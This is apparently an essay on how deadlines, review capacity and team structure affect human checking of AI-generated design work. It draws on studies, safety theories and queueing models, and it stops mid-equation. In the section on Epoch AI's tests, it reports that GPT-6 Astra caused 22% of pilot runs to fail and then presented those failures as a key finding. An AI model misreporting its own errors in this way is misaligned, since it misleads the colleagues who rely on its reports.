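# Time pressure, workflow and the checking of AI output in design organisations

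## What it means for a design team to rely on AI output

A design organisation mainly produces descriptions of things that do not exist yet. An architecture practice produces drawings for a contractor to build from. An engineering design group produces calculations and models, and a user-experience (UX) team produces screens and the text on them. A software product team produces the working product itself, as code. In all of these organisations, much of the daily work builds on what a colleague finished earlier.

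Surveys find that many designers, architects and developers now use AI for part of their work. Colleagues build on the resulting summaries, drawings, prototypes and code as they would on any other work. Whether anyone checks this output first depends partly on the person using the AI, but also on deadlines, how many hours a qualified reviewer has, the order in which people work, and what the team rewards.

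### One piece of work, from brief to release

Design trades use different terms, but a job usually passes through similar stages. It starts with a brief, which states what the client or the users need. Designers respond with concepts, which are rough alternatives, then pick one and work it out in detail, down to dimensions or error messages. Someone more senior reviews the result. The last stage is release, when the drawings go to the building site or the software goes to its users. Along the way, the work goes through handoffs, where one person's or team's output becomes another's input. A team's workflow structure is who does what in which order, who hands work to whom, and where review takes place.

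A hypothetical five-person product team runs an appointment-booking app for medical clinics. It has a product manager, a designer, two engineers and a team lead, who is the only person senior enough to review everyone else's work. A feature that lets patients move their own appointments is due for release on Friday. AI output becomes part of the work four times that week.

| Day | What the AI produces | Who could check it, and against what |
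|---|---|---|
| Monday | A summary of twelve patient interviews, which becomes the brief | The product manager, against the transcripts |
| Tuesday | Four concept screens | The designer, against the brief and the transcripts |
| Wednesday | Detailed screens, with all their text | The designer or the lead, against the brief, or by watching a patient try them |
| Wednesday and Thursday | The code, in two pull requests | The other engineer or the lead, by reading it and running tests |

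A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others review before someone merges it. On Tuesday the designer looks at the AI's four concepts before sketching any of their own, which is AI-first order. In human-first order, the designer would sketch before looking at the AI's concepts.

Now suppose that Monday's summary omits that three of the twelve patients said they use their own account to book for a child or an elderly parent. The concepts, detailed screens and code therefore allow for only one patient per account. The tests pass because the engineers wrote them to match the screens. A week after release, a mother tries to move her son's vaccination and moves her own scan instead. Someone who spent an hour reading the transcripts on Monday would probably have caught the omission. Fixing it after release requires new screens, new code and a round of phone calls to clinics. Later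 work caused by an error that got past review is called rework.

This can happen even on a diligent team. Suppose the lead has four free hours on Thursday to check five things: the summary, the chosen concept, the detailed screens and two pull requests. A careful look at each takes an hour and a half, so checking all five would take seven and a half hours. Review capacity, meaning the hours of qualified human attention available for checking in a given period, is only four hours here, so the lead has to skip something or skim everything.

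It is also unclear whose omission it was. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, use a standard definition of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. They argue that an AI agent can take on tasks in such a team but cannot be entirely responsible for its decisions or actions. So a person is responsible for the summary. This could be the product manager who passed it on or the lead who approved what followed, and each may assume the other has read the transcripts.

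### Reliance, trust and checking

Reliance means acting on an AI output. The product manager relies on the summary when they forward it as the brief. Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, or worse than what the person would have decided on their own. Underreliance means rejecting or redoing an output that was right.

| | The team accepts it | The team rejects or redoes it |
|---|---|---|
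| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance: wasted hours |
| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance: rework later | Appropriate rejection |

Both kinds of mistake hurt the team. A rule that people must redo everything the AI produces would end overreliance, but the team would spend its week redoing screens that were already fine.

Real design work doesn't fit these four cells well. A concept can be usable and still be worse than what the designer would have drawn, which is why the definition of overreliance has a second half. An output can also be partly right, like a screen with a sensible layout and a misleading warning. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists partly correct and subjective outputs among the reasons older measures of overreliance work poorly for large language models, the systems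 behind most current AI tools.

The table also doesn't show whether anyone checked the AI output. Checking, or verification, is any work done to find out whether an AI output is fit for use. A product manager who forwards a correct summary without reading it is in the same cell as one who compared it with the transcripts line by line. If the summaries are right nine times out of ten, a manager who never checks them will decide correctly nine times out of ten. That manager would score well in an experiment that measured only final decisions, but not in one that recorded whether people opened the transcripts.

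Trust is an attitude towards the AI, distinct from reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of how another party will act. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they use questionnaires that ask people how far they agree that a system is dependable. Reliance is behaviour, which can be recorded. For example, an experimenter can record whether someone changed their answer after seeing the AI's, and a company can look up which pull requests it merged and how fast.

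The distinction between trust and reliance matters because the relationship between them is not linear, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. Trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but the wish to save time or reduce workload also affects what people do. At seven on Thursday evening, the lead might rate the coding tool three out of seven for trustworthiness and still approve its pull request. A survey about trust would not record that approval. Asking "do you check AI output?" would at least address behaviour, though the answers would depend on people remembering and reporting it correctly.

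Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one possible cause of overreliance. A lead shows this bias if they see "no problems found" from an AI code reviewer and feel no need to open the file. If the lead wants to open the file but has run out of time, the cause is time pressure, though the same faulty code is released. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, some researchers explain overreliance by mental mechanisms such as automation bias and complacency, while others point to interfaces without friction or to organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. The remedy depends on the cause, since training people to be more sceptical does little for a reviewer who has no time to check.

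Time pressure also needs to be distinguished from performance pressure. Time pressure means having, or feeling one has, less time than the task needs. An engineer who believes the Friday deadline is fixed is under time pressure even if the product manager would have accepted Monday. Performance pressure comes from stakes, targets or being judged, with or without a time limit. If the team learns that the director of the largest clinic will be watching Friday's launch, performance pressure increases but the time available stays the same. The two tend to occur together at work, so it is hard to tell from workplace data which one caused the harm. Laboratory experiments can impose a time limit without raising the stakes, and such experiments have found that time limits change reliance on AI.

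### Why design work is hard to check

Some professional work comes with a check built in. Take a floor beam that rests on a support at each end, spans 6 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons on every metre of its length. The largest bending moment, which is the turning effect that the beam has to resist, equals the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight:

M = wL² / 8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kilonewton-metres

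A second engineer can check the arithmetic in an AI-drafted calculation in a minute or two without forming an opinion about the building. Engineers can test code in much the same way, by writing down what the program should return and running it to see whether the result matches. Neither check shows whether the inputs are right. The arithmetic can be correct even if 10 kilonewtons is the wrong load for a room that the client plans to fill with bookshelves. The clinic app passed every test its engineers wrote, but those tests could not show whether the engineers had specified the right behaviour.

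Concept screens have no equivalent of the 45. All four of Tuesday's screens might work, so a reviewer has to go back to the brief, and perhaps to the patients, to judge them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that research on overreliance has mostly studied fields with clear evaluation criteria, such as medicine and programming, and that overreliance is harder to detect without a benchmark for a correct answer. Findings from tasks with a known correct answer therefore apply fairly safely to the engineers' code but much less safely to the designer's concepts.

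Design faults also tend to appear late. The family-account problem emerged only when real families used the accounts, and nobody may notice that a hospital corridor is slightly too narrow until someone tries to turn a bed in it. Until a fault appears, skipping the check looks like good judgement, because Friday's release went smoothly and the lead got home on time.

A pencil sketch looks unfinished, so a colleague can see at a glance that the designer is still thinking. An AI concept can look finished within a minute, with real typography and plausible text on every button. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake stylistic polish for reliability because current models default to fluent, confident output and cannot reliably express uncertainty. They are writing about language, so applying their point to screens and renderings is a modest extrapolation.

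In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2026) argues that AI masters UX tasks in order of how easily people can verify the results. He predicts that AI will draft screens for experts to revise in 2026 and do all checkable UX work by 2030. These dates are one practitioner's forecast, but if the order is right, the output most likely to need checking would also be the hardest for design teams to check.

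### Whether current models still need checking

Models have improved so quickly that a team could reasonably ask whether checking their output still matters. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges it to be often at expert level. Mollick finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (made-up facts). A reviewer therefore has fewer faults to find, but a quick scan for wrong facts will miss a larger share of those that remain.

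Incident records offer weak evidence about overreliance on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and had three language models label each one. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. The database contains only incidents that somebody chose to report, so it cannot show how often unchecked output causes harm, and it does not cover the models of late 2026.

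Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has addressed the question more directly by giving models its own staff's work. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are a poor guide here because many cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from early 2026, proposed trying AI on tasks that people regularly do at work. Senior researcher Anson Ho tried this with parts of their own job, and the AI failed every task.

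Epoch ran a larger version in October 2026, described in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Epoch gave each model roughly the context that a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and allowed one attempt per task with no human help. It scored the results against a rubric of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

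The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it. Two of their examples could have come from a design team:

- Fable 5.1 had plenty of samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart with too much information in it. Epoch's own designer, given the same task, made a clean and simple one.
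- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they may generate, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models can do.

The second is more worrying for anyone who uses the work later. A colleague who read only the write-up would see an interesting result and would have to open the run logs to discover that it came from a set-up mistake.

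*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch's November results for six newer models, including the two in the title, on real work tasks. None of them met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A team that picked its model by benchmark score would still have had to check the output.

The leaders' average of 65% in October means that a typical output meets about two-thirds of the requirements, not that 65 outputs in 100 were ready to use. There is no indication of which requirements are met. On a list of twenty, the output would meet thirteen, and someone would have to check all twenty to find the seven it missed.

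The test is a limited guide to design teams. Epoch is a research organisation, and the test covered only 11 tasks, only some of which were design in the ordinary sense. Models had a single attempt at each task, which probably makes them look worse than they would in a studio, where a designer can send a draft back with comments. But Epoch's graders had a written rubric, while the lead of the clinic team has only four hours on a Thursday for checking, so the team may miss faults that the graders would catch.

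The need for checking is also shrinking task by task. Hong and colleagues dropped one basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch could do this because it had graded the model's charts against its own standard. The clinic team has no such grades for interview summaries or concept screens.

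## Theories of how work pressure erodes checking

The lead of the clinic team has four hours to do seven and a half hours of checking, and the team has no rule about what to skip. Researchers were studying choices like this long before generative AI, mostly in places where a missed check could kill someone, such as coal mines, chemical plants and spacecraft. They disagree about why checking suffers. Some blame how a team divides its work, others blame the job of supervising a machine, and others think pressure slowly weakens good habits.

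### Same machines, different work organisation

In 1949 the Tavistock Institute in London was studying British coal mining, where productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation. One of its trainees, the former miner Ken Bamforth, returned to a colliery where he had once worked. He found small groups swapping roles and shifts and largely supervising themselves, with high output and few absences. His colleague Eric Trist describes the visit in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981).

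Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, described how mechanisation had changed coal mining. Miners had worked in small teams that did every task themselves. The longwall method put machines on a much longer coal face and divided the tasks among three shifts. After that, nobody could see the whole job, and groups blamed each other for problems, according to the summary in *Sociotechnical Systems*, by the podcast Talking About Organizations. Trist came to describe a workplace as a socio-technical system, meaning that its results depend on how well the equipment and the organisation of the people fit together. The same machine can therefore give different results in workplaces that organise people differently.

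Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, tested this by comparing two longwall units at neighbouring pits that worked the same coal seam with the same cutting technology. In one, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. In the other, 41 men rotated through the tasks and split one pay packet equally.

| | 14 separate groups | One shared team |
|---|---|---|
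| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The last row allows for differences in the seam and in the haulage that carried the coal away.

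Most of the extra work in the divided unit came from one group making work for another. The men who cut the coal were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some behind for the next group to dig out. That group was paid by the ton and took little care over how its roof supports would affect the next shift. Nobody objected to inheriting extra work, because it was paid, so no group had a reason to check whether its work was fit for the next one to use. Managers were so used to the result that they considered the unit good and normal.

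The clinic team could easily work the same way. Suppose the product manager's target is to send out the brief by Monday evening, and the engineers' target is a number of merged pull requests. The missing family accounts then don't affect the product manager's target, and fixing them later counts as productive work for the engineers. If all five people were responsible for the finished feature, and the designer had sat in on a few interviews, the AI would have produced the same summary, but someone would have had both a reason and the knowledge to question it.

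The comparison covers only one unit of each kind. Trist and colleagues accept that it shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expect the best divided units to outproduce the worst shared ones. The two units also differed in pay, rotation and group structure, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

The mining records also offer weak evidence about time pressure. Trist and colleagues followed the shared team and a similar one next to it for 20 months. Towards the end, the men had about 5% less working time at the face and more material to move. More stone went out with the coal, and the teams extracted less of the coal available to them, so sharing the work had not fully protected its quality. But the seam was also getting stonier, and the bonus paid only for coal, so the reduced working time may not have been the main cause.

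### Why supervising a machine is hard

The coal-cutting machines replaced muscle. In process plants and aircraft cockpits, machines had also begun to make decisions, with people supervising them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that this leaves people with the hardest part of the job:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets whatever is left, plus the duty of watching the machine.
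2. People are bad at watching. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.
3. The operator no longer does the job by hand, so their skill fades.
4. When the machine fails, something unusual is probably happening. The operator then needs more skill than before and has less.

Operators also lose track of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly can't do that, and has to decide with very little information. The clinic team's lead is in a similar position on Thursday, because an engineer who had written the booking code by hand would remember why it allows one patient per account, but the lead has to work that out from AI-written files. With a deadline close, it is tempting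 to approve the code without doing so.

Bainbridge also points out that companies install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" when the machine's decisions are beyond the operator's own judgement. That seems too strong for much of design work. Checking is often easier than doing when there is something independent to check against, like a transcript. The product manager can notice that three patients are missing from the AI's summary of the interviews without being able to write a better one. Bainbridge's point applies more to the concept screens, which have no such reference.

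The half-hour limit probably tells us little about design reviewers, since it comes from studies of people watching for rare events as they happen, whereas a pull request stays available until someone reads it. The loss of skill seems more relevant. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A designer who has only ever revised AI-generated screens might similarly lack the skills that come from designing them by hand.

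Bainbridge argues that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. Busy people don't always accept what the machine gives them, though. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that people with a light load let the computer do most of the task assignment, while people with a heavy load overrode it much more often. A designer short of time might likewise discard the AI's screens and reuse an old template. That could be underreliance, and it involves no more checking than accepting the screens without reviewing them.

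### Attention and competing tasks

People who supervise a machine usually have other things to attend to. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, brought together studies of automation bias and of complacency, which means watching a machine too little because it usually works. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately. The review explains both by where people direct their attention.

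Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Manual tasks stop if the person ignores them, while the automated task carries on by itself, so it makes some sense to attend to the manual ones. This does no harm until the machine makes a mistake. On Thursday the clinic team's lead has a broken test server, a client waiting for a call and an AI summary, and only the summary already looks finished.

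Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and simple practice or training did not remove them. More specific training can help somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, exposed some participants to failures of a diagnostic aid while they were learning to use it in a simulated plant. They checked the aid more afterwards, though still not always enough. So a reminder to be careful will probably help the lead less than an hour in which someone else takes the client's call. Researchers have also tested another obvious remedy, adding a second checker, in experiments with flight crews.

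The 2010 review predates generative AI. A wrong alarm is a single signal that an operator can compare with a few instruments, but a wrong interview summary may be two pages long with one sentence missing.

### How skipped checks become normal

Competing tasks can explain why checking fails on a particular day. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, asks why organisations move towards accidents over months and years, even when nobody intends to take more risk.

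Rasmussen pictures work as taking place within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. Beyond the second, people have more work than they can bear. Beyond the third, the work is no longer good enough to be safe. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from the first boundary, and workers look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures move it towards the third. People also vary how they do things from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and variations that save money or effort tend to last.

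Organisations usually have several layers of checks so that one can catch what another misses. Rasmussen argues that the layers also hide the drift, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others still work. Suppose the clinic team's drafts contain one serious fault a month, and three people each independently catch half of the faults that reach them. One fault in eight gets through, or one every eight months. If one person stops checking, one in four gets through, or one every four months. The risk has doubled, but the team could go a whole season without noticing. The real team's risk is higher because its checks aren't independent, as the tests written to match the screens showed.

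Each person's safety margin therefore depends on what everyone else has skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people had decided on passenger numbers, cargo, berths and schedules. Each was trying to be cost-effective, and it would have been hard for any of them to see how all the decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if one particular mistake had not triggered the accident, another probably would have done so later.

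Rasmussen therefore doubts the usual remedies. People tend to adapt to an extra safety margin by using it up, and a safety campaign counters work pressure only while it lasts. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. The clinic team could have someone compare every fifth AI summary with its transcripts and post the number of omissions on the wall.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel looks at the same pressure one task at a time. In *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013), a presentation on what he calls the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, he argues that people and organisations always trade the resources they spend preparing an activity against those they spend doing it. A designer who reads transcripts on Monday has less time for the screens. The same shortcut usually works and occasionally fails, so a product manager who forwards ten summaries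 unread, one of them wrong, has acted the same way each time.

Hollnagel's 2009 book on the principle lists the excuses people use to save time, including that someone else has already checked the work or will check it later. Unlike Rasmussen's drift, the trade-off can shift in either direction, so people can be more thorough again when they have more time.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is a study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart after launch in January 1986 when a seal in a booster rocket failed, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. They treated it as a warning, studied it and judged the risk acceptable. The next flight came back safely, which made the same judgement easier the next time. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers and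 managers mostly followed their own procedures, while their idea of an acceptable seal changed.

On the clinic team, this might begin in March, when the product manager skips the transcripts to meet a deadline and feels uneasy about it. The release goes well. By June nobody thinks of reading transcripts as part of the job, and a designer who joins in July never learns that it was. In one respect the clinic team would be worse off than NASA, whose engineers at least examined the damaged seals. If the product manager doesn't open the transcripts and nobody finds an omission, the team counts the release as another success.

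### Applying the theories to generative AI

Much of the work applying these ideas to generative AI is still commentary. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's ideas to offices where AI agents do the work and a person monitors them, ready to step in. At a June 2026 panel on AI in socio-technical terms (STS Roundtable, 2026), one participant described a two-hour conversation with the AI assistant Copilot that began in distrust. As the tool proved competent, the participant handed more over to it, and the work became "a collaborative effort".

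That sounds like a sensible way to learn what a tool can do. It is also what the early stages of Vaughan's process would look like, since each good result justifies a little less checking. The two differ in whether the person examined the results along the way or only saw that nothing went wrong.

A team's experience with an AI model also goes out of date faster than an operator's experience with a plant. Epoch AI's November test included successors to the two models that had led its October test. The newer model will often be better, so old habits of checking may be stricter than necessary. But if Mollick is right that the remaining faults are harder to describe, the team may also be looking for the wrong faults.

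### Explaining failures and predicting them

The main objection to these theories is that they can explain any failure afterwards but rarely predict how often failures will happen. Rasmussen's theory fits either outcome of the clinic release, since the team can be said to have drifted over the boundary if it goes wrong and to be still drifting towards it if it goes well. The choice of cases makes this worse, because Rasmussen's evidence for drift comes from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and Vaughan started from Challenger. Estimating a rate would also require studying organisations that cut the same corners and had no accident.

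The objection is weaker against Trist and colleagues, who measured two ways of working side by side, and against Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed experiments. It is strongest against the theory of drift. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, notes that Rasmussen's diagram doesn't specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries are.

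Krasnovsky tries to supply these for running software. When one program's request to another fails, it can try again. A retry may succeed, but it adds load, so engineers limit retries. Krasnovsky recorded two runs in which retries made up 16.67% of attempts, against a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to 16.67% in one run and had just risen to it in the other. In a snapshot, the two systems would look equally safe, although the second was moving towards the limit.

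The same would be true of checking. Two leads who each read 60% of pull requests properly could be in very different situations if one read 90% last spring and the other 30%. But Krasnovsky's method leaves out organisational pressures, the part of Rasmussen's theory that concerns deadlines. Its limits are administrative and have no established link to real service failures, and Krasnovsky has not validated its projections as forecasts. Design review has no agreed figure for the minimum amount of checking. Queueing models of review are one attempt to quantify the problem.

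The theories don't give rates, but they lead to different expectations about deadlines. None of them is about AI in design teams, so the predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Theory | What should happen to checking under a deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trist and colleagues: divided work | It falls most where each person answers only for their own step | It falls equally in teams that share responsibility |
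| Bainbridge: supervision | People still look but catch less, especially if they no longer do the work by hand | Hurried reviewers catch as many faults as unhurried ones |
| Parasuraman and Manzey: attention | It falls most when the reviewer has other tasks to do | It falls just as much when reviewing is the only task |
| Rasmussen: drift | It declines over many releases under steady pressure | It holds steady for years under the same pressure |
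| Hollnagel: trade-off | It falls before the deadline and recovers afterwards | It is the same in busy and quiet weeks |
| Vaughan: normalisation | A skipped check stays skipped if nothing goes wrong | People resume the check unprompted once they have time |

A survey that asks people how they behave under deadlines can't separate Hollnagel's account from Vaughan's, because in both, people check less as a deadline approaches. Code review records can, if they cover enough time to show whether reviewers check more carefully again in quiet weeks. If Hollnagel's account fits the clinic team, moving the release from Friday to Monday could be enough to get the transcripts read. If Vaughan's fits, the team would use the extra days for something else unless somebody deliberately reinstated the check.

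## Mathematical models of when checking pays

Hollnagel argued that people trade thoroughness against efficiency, but gave no way to calculate how much checking to give up to meet a deadline. Several researchers have since expressed this trade-off in equations, most of them with AI output in mind. The people in most of these models know the consequences of checking and of not checking, and weigh them correctly. If such a person lets a faulty draft through, neither carelessness nor automation bias can be the reason. The models can't show how real reviewers behave, but they can show changes that would be enough to make a sensible person stop checking.

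### Accepting an answer or working it out

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model one person who has a task and an AI's answer to it. The person can accept the answer or solve the task alone. The choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the person's own answer would be right.
- γ (gamma) is the reward for a right answer.
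- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the effort cost of solving the task, which Holstein and colleagues describe as time or cognitive load.

Each option has an expected value:

Accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

Solve: P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

The person accepts if the first line is at least as large as the second. The β on its own cancels, and dividing by γ + β leaves the rule:

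P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If effort didn't matter, the person would use whichever answer was more likely to be right. The need for effort lowers the standard the AI has to meet, especially when little is at stake.

Suppose the clinic team's designer has to write the rules for when patients may move an appointment. The designer would get them right 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and γ + β is 10. At an effort cost of 0.5, the threshold is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The AI's accuracy is below that, so the designer writes the rules. At an effort cost of 1.5, the threshold is 0.75, and the designer accepts the AI's rules even though they are twice as likely to be wrong. The designer switches at an effort cost of 1, which is what the extra ten percentage points of accuracy are worth to them.

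One could interpret a deadline as a rise in λ, since an hour spent on the rules is an hour taken from other work that is due soon. Holstein and colleagues ran an experiment with the model on paying people a bonus for independent work, but every group had the same five-minute limit, so the experiment can't show what a tighter limit would do.

A deadline could also change P_H, the designer's own accuracy. If hurrying cut it from 90% to 78%, accepting the AI's answer would be the better choice even if effort didn't matter. People who rely more on AI under time pressure are therefore not necessarily overrelying on it. To show overreliance, an experiment has to measure how well they would have done alone in the same time.

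### Checking as a third option

Holstein and colleagues' rule leaves out what design teams mostly do, which is look over the AI's draft and fix it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds this option. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, use the AI's output unchecked, or check it and redo the task if they find an error. More checking finds more errors, with diminishing returns.

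In this model, a small change in skill or cost can switch a worker from doing all the work by hand to giving it all to the AI. The worker's payoff is linear in the share of work given to the AI, so splitting the work is never the best choice. Adding a cost that grows with AI use makes the switch gradual, but some workers still hand over work they would have done better themselves.

A better AI can therefore lead to worse work. In Huang and colleagues' default example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. Suppose doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to 1.2 on the same scale, and the worker is too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Handing the task over would lose 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 through lower accuracy, more than the effort it saves, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70%,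 the loss falls to 0.7, so the worker hands the task over and the output is right 70% of the time instead of 75%.

Huang and colleagues also add a time budget to the model, which must cover either doing the task by hand or checking the AI's version. When the budget is tight, some workers who would have worked by hand use the AI unchecked instead. A tight budget differs from a task that takes more effort, because higher stakes can justify more effort but can't add time. A designer with one hour left can't draw screens that take five hours, however much the designer cares about them.

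In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) model a decision-maker with limited attention and find that accurate machine input can lead that person to think harder when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. One possible explanation is that someone with no time would otherwise have guessed, and the machine's input gives them a reason to look.

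### A queue of tasks

An individual's decision about one task ignores the other tasks waiting. On Thursday the team lead has five things to check, and every minute on one of them delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build a model of this situation:

1. Tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per hour. The reviewing team handles them one at a time.
2. Without AI, the team does each task by hand.
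3. With AI, a draft costs almost no human time, and a reviewer spends *r* hours checking it.
4. Some errors escape. A longer review catches more of them, but each extra minute catches fewer than the last.
5. An escaped error comes back as rework for the same team.

The human time for an AI task is the review time, *r*, plus the time to repair any errors the review misses. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a review takes half an hour, errors escape review in 15% of tasks, and the repair then takes about 2.33 hours on average. The mean human time per task is 0.5 + 0.15 × 2.33 ≈ 0.85 hours, compared with 1 hour by hand.

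AI saves an average of nine minutes per task but makes task times much less predictable. With AI, most tasks take half an hour, but the other 15% average nearly three hours. Queueing theory measures this spread by the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. It is 0.10 by hand and 1.25 with AI.

To see why spread matters, let *m* be the mean time per task, *s* the mean of the squared time, and *W* the average wait before anyone starts on a task. A new task has to wait for two things:

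- **The job in progress.** The team is busy for a fraction *a* × *m* of the time. When it is busy, the current job has *s*/(2*m*) hours left on average. This is more than half a typical job, because long jobs fill more of the day and a new task is more likely to arrive during one.
- **The tasks already in line.** There are *a* × *W* of these on average, and each takes *m* hours.

Adding these gives W = am × s/(2m) + aW × m, which rearranges to the standard waiting-time formula:

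W = a × s / (2 × (1 − a × m))

The mean squared time is m² × (1 + squared variation), which comes to 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI. At 0.5 tasks an hour:

By hand: W = 0.5 × 1.10 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.55 hours

With AI: W = 0.5 × 1.63 / (2 × 0.575) = 0.71 hours

With AI, the wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes even though the average task takes less time. The team is busy less often when a task arrives, but when it is busy, the current job has an average of 57 minutes left instead of 33. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between faster tasks and longer waits the variance wedge.

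The order reverses above about 0.76 tasks an hour. By then the manual team has so little slack that saving nine minutes a task matters more than the added spread. The formula gives these figures, in hours:

| Tasks per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, with AI | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
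| 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| 0.90 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |

The wedge looks much less serious in the last two columns. At 0.5 tasks an hour, AI adds about nine minutes of waiting and removes nine minutes of work, so tasks finish at almost the same time as they would by hand. In this example, AI never delays completion by much more than a minute at any arrival rate. But if a longer tail of rework raised the squared variation from 1.25 to 3, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would be 1.26 hours, and tasks would finish over half an hour later than by hand.

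Bartolucci and Vivo chose these values as an illustration. They consider the spread of AI task times the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare failures that may appear long after a task looks finished.

In the model, AI can also help an overloaded team keep up, but only if review plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand. When 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, the manual team receives 1.1 hours of work every hour and its queue grows without limit. Using AI for every task would reduce the load to 0.94 hours, and the team would need to use it for at least 61% of tasks to keep up. If the average repair took 3 hours 20 minutes instead of 2 hours 20, AI would save no time, however quickly it produced the drafts.

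### Why scrutiny falls when the queue is long

The calculation above gives every draft the same half-hour review. A real reviewer glances at a draft and decides how closely to read it. Bartolucci and Vivo model that decision with four quantities:

- π (pi) is the risk, judged from the glance, that the draft contains an error.
- K is the loss if an error escapes.
- κ (kappa) is how quickly review finds errors. After *r* hours, the remaining risk is π × e^(−κr).
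- θ (theta) is the cost of an hour of reviewer time, counted as delay to everything else in the queue.

The reviewer chooses *r* to make the total cost as small as possible:

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

One more unit of review costs θ and reduces the expected loss by κKπe^(−κr). It makes sense to continue until the two are equal, which gives the review time:

r = (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ)

This is positive only if κKπ is greater than θ. The reviewer therefore opens a draft only if its risk is above a threshold:

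π* = θ/(κK)

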